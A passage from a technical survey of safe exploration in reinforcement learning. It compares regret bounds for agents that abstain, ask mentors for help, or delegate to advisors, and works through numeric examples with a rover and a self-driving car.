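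The agent takes a long time to become independent. With a discount factor of 0.99, mentors following the theorem's schedule are still in control on about 70% of steps after a million steps, and on about 4% after a trillion.

### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

If the designers know which actions lead to ruin, they can block exactly those. A filter like the one Oh and colleagues analysed then preserves the best safe behaviour, and the agent can explore the remaining actions freely.

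Even when a safe action is always available, such as staying on the plateau, the learner needs a way to generalise from what it has tried to what it has not. SOOPER needs this too, although it has a safe backup policy.

### Abstaining far from familiar conditions

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) combines a safe action with an assumption about similarity. In each round, the learner sees an input x, which is a list of n numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining earns 0. Committing means running an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The learner observes a noisy reward only when it commits.

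Take a self-driving car whose software works well in dry weather. Here x is the amount of rain, committing means driving, and abstaining means staying parked. The analysis assumes that:

- Committing has a positive expected reward at x = 0.
- The expected reward from committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and the learner knows L.
- The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which the learner does not know.
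- The noise has a known limit σ on its spread.

The algorithm always abstains if x is further than ln T from the origin. It divides the remaining region into bins of width w = T^(−1/(n+2)) and records the average reward from committing in each. It stops committing in a bin once

average reward + allowance for chance + L√n·w < 0

For a million rounds and n = 1, the car never drives if the rain exceeds 13.8, and each bin is 0.01 wide. If L = 1, a single drive can lose at most about 14 on average, which matters little over a million rounds, so within the trusted region the algorithm keeps driving until the data show that driving is harmful.

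The bin width balances two losses. Finding out that a bin is harmful costs up to about 1/w, and there are about 1/wⁿ bins, so the total is about 1/w^(n+1). In bins where the average is close to zero, the learner may never find out, and it loses up to about w per round, or wT in total. For n = 1 and a million rounds, both come to 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The full regret bound is of order

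(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr[distance ≥ ln T]

The last term is the reward lost by abstaining far from the origin. If, for every distance R, a share 1/R² of inputs lies farther than R from the origin, this term is about 5,200 over a million rounds. For any fixed input distribution, both terms grow more slowly than T.

The logarithms matter in practice. A learner that always abstains has regret of at most T. If L + σ² = 1 and other constants are ignored, the bound falls below T only after about 24 million rounds for n = 1 and about 10⁹⁹ rounds for n = 5.

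Liaw and Plaut also show why the distance limit is necessary. If the distribution of inputs has such heavy tails that the average distance is infinite, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input lies at distance T, a learner could lose about LT by trying once or T by never trying, as in the rover's dilemma.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that this protection is limited. It allows any particular loss if the run is long enough, and the model has no states in which the learner could become trapped. The theorem does not protect against a crash that counts as a loss of 14 but destroys the car.

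Abstaining can also help a learner that imitates an expert under changed conditions. For one such method, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives a sample bound of order H²C² log|Π|/ε², where H is the number of steps, C the largest penalty for a mistake, |Π| the number of candidate policies and ε the permitted regret. This regret counts only mistakes made before the learner stops, not the reward lost by stopping.

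### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

When a mentor is available, an agent can ask what to do instead of abstaining. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe in all T rounds. This standard is demanding because a risk of 0.01% per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's, and total regret, not just the average per round, has to approach zero as T grows.

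A mentor alone does not make this possible. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In their example, there are many more kinds of situation than queries, and the agent cannot infer the right action in one kind from the right action in another. It has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from wrong guesses accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain.

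They therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. They also assume local generalisation, meaning that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. The agent queries the mentor at random times and learns from the answers to predict the mentor's actions. Before it acts on a prediction, it looks for a similar input for which the mentor chose the predicted action, and if it finds none, it asks the mentor.

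The 2025 paper extends this method to reward in MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and no resets. Suppose the states have one dimension, the run lasts a million steps and L = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the calculation is as follows:

1. The agent asks at random on about 32,000 steps, which leaves about 32 steps on which its prediction is wrong.
2. It acts on a prediction only if the mentor chose the same action within a distance of 0.001, which requires about 1,000 further queries. Each wrong action then changes the probabilities of the next states by at most about 0.001.
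3. The changes add up to about 0.032. In the worst case, such a change costs all the remaining reward, up to a million, so the total regret is about 32,000.

For n dimensions, regret and the number of queries are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). In the 2024 paper, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table gives the values for a million steps, again without constants and logarithms.

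| Dimensions | Added risk of catastrophe, 2024 | Queries, 2024 | Reward regret, 2025 | Queries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 534,000 | 534,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks for help on more than half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and reliable detection of unfamiliar situations remains an open problem. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of queries.

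### When help leads to the true optimum

The agent of Plaut and colleagues learns only from the mentor's choices and never uses rewards, so it is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's learner can do much better than its advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability above some known ε. If all actions are safe, an advisor that picks actions at random meets both conditions, although a learner that always delegated to it would have linear regret.

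The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and drops those that become too improbable. It repeatedly draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

An advisor of this kind resolves the rover's dilemma. Suppose the advisor has a 1% chance of entering the crater each day in the good world and never enters it in the bad one. The rover delegates for up to 500 days. If the advisor has not entered the crater by then, the rover stays on the plateau. In the good world, the advisor has only a 0.7% chance of not entering within 500 days, so the expected regret is about 80. In the bad world, the expected regret is zero.

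In general, regret is of order (1−γ)^(−3/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). For γ = 0.9999, a horizon of about 10,000 steps, these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants and problem size. The regret bound also grows as N^1.5 with the number of hypotheses N, so with 100 hypotheses it is uninformative unless the horizon exceeds about 10¹² steps.

### Comparing the benchmarks

If the rover breaks down in the crater on the first day, its regret is 5,000 against the best policy from the start, but from the second day on it loses nothing against the best policy from its current position. A mentor benchmark can also miss a loss. If the mentor stays on the plateau in the good world, a rover that does the same has no regret against the mentor but 5,000 against the true optimum.

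| Result | Knowledge or help | Benchmark | Does meeting it mean reaching the true optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic optimality | None | Best policy from the current position | No, a ruined agent can meet it |
| Cohen and Hutter | Mentor | Mentor, from the current position | Only if the mentor is optimal and the agent has not already ruined itself |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | One or more mentors | Best mentor, from the current position | Only if a mentor is optimal and the agent has not already ruined itself |
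| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Mentor and similarity between inputs | Mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe | No, it does not measure other rewards |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Mentor and similarity between states | Mentor's total reward from the same start | Only if the mentor is optimal |
| Liaw and Plaut | Safe action and known smoothness | Better action for every input | Yes, in a model without states |
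| Kosoy | Advisor who avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Best policy from the start | Yes, for finitely many states and hypotheses |
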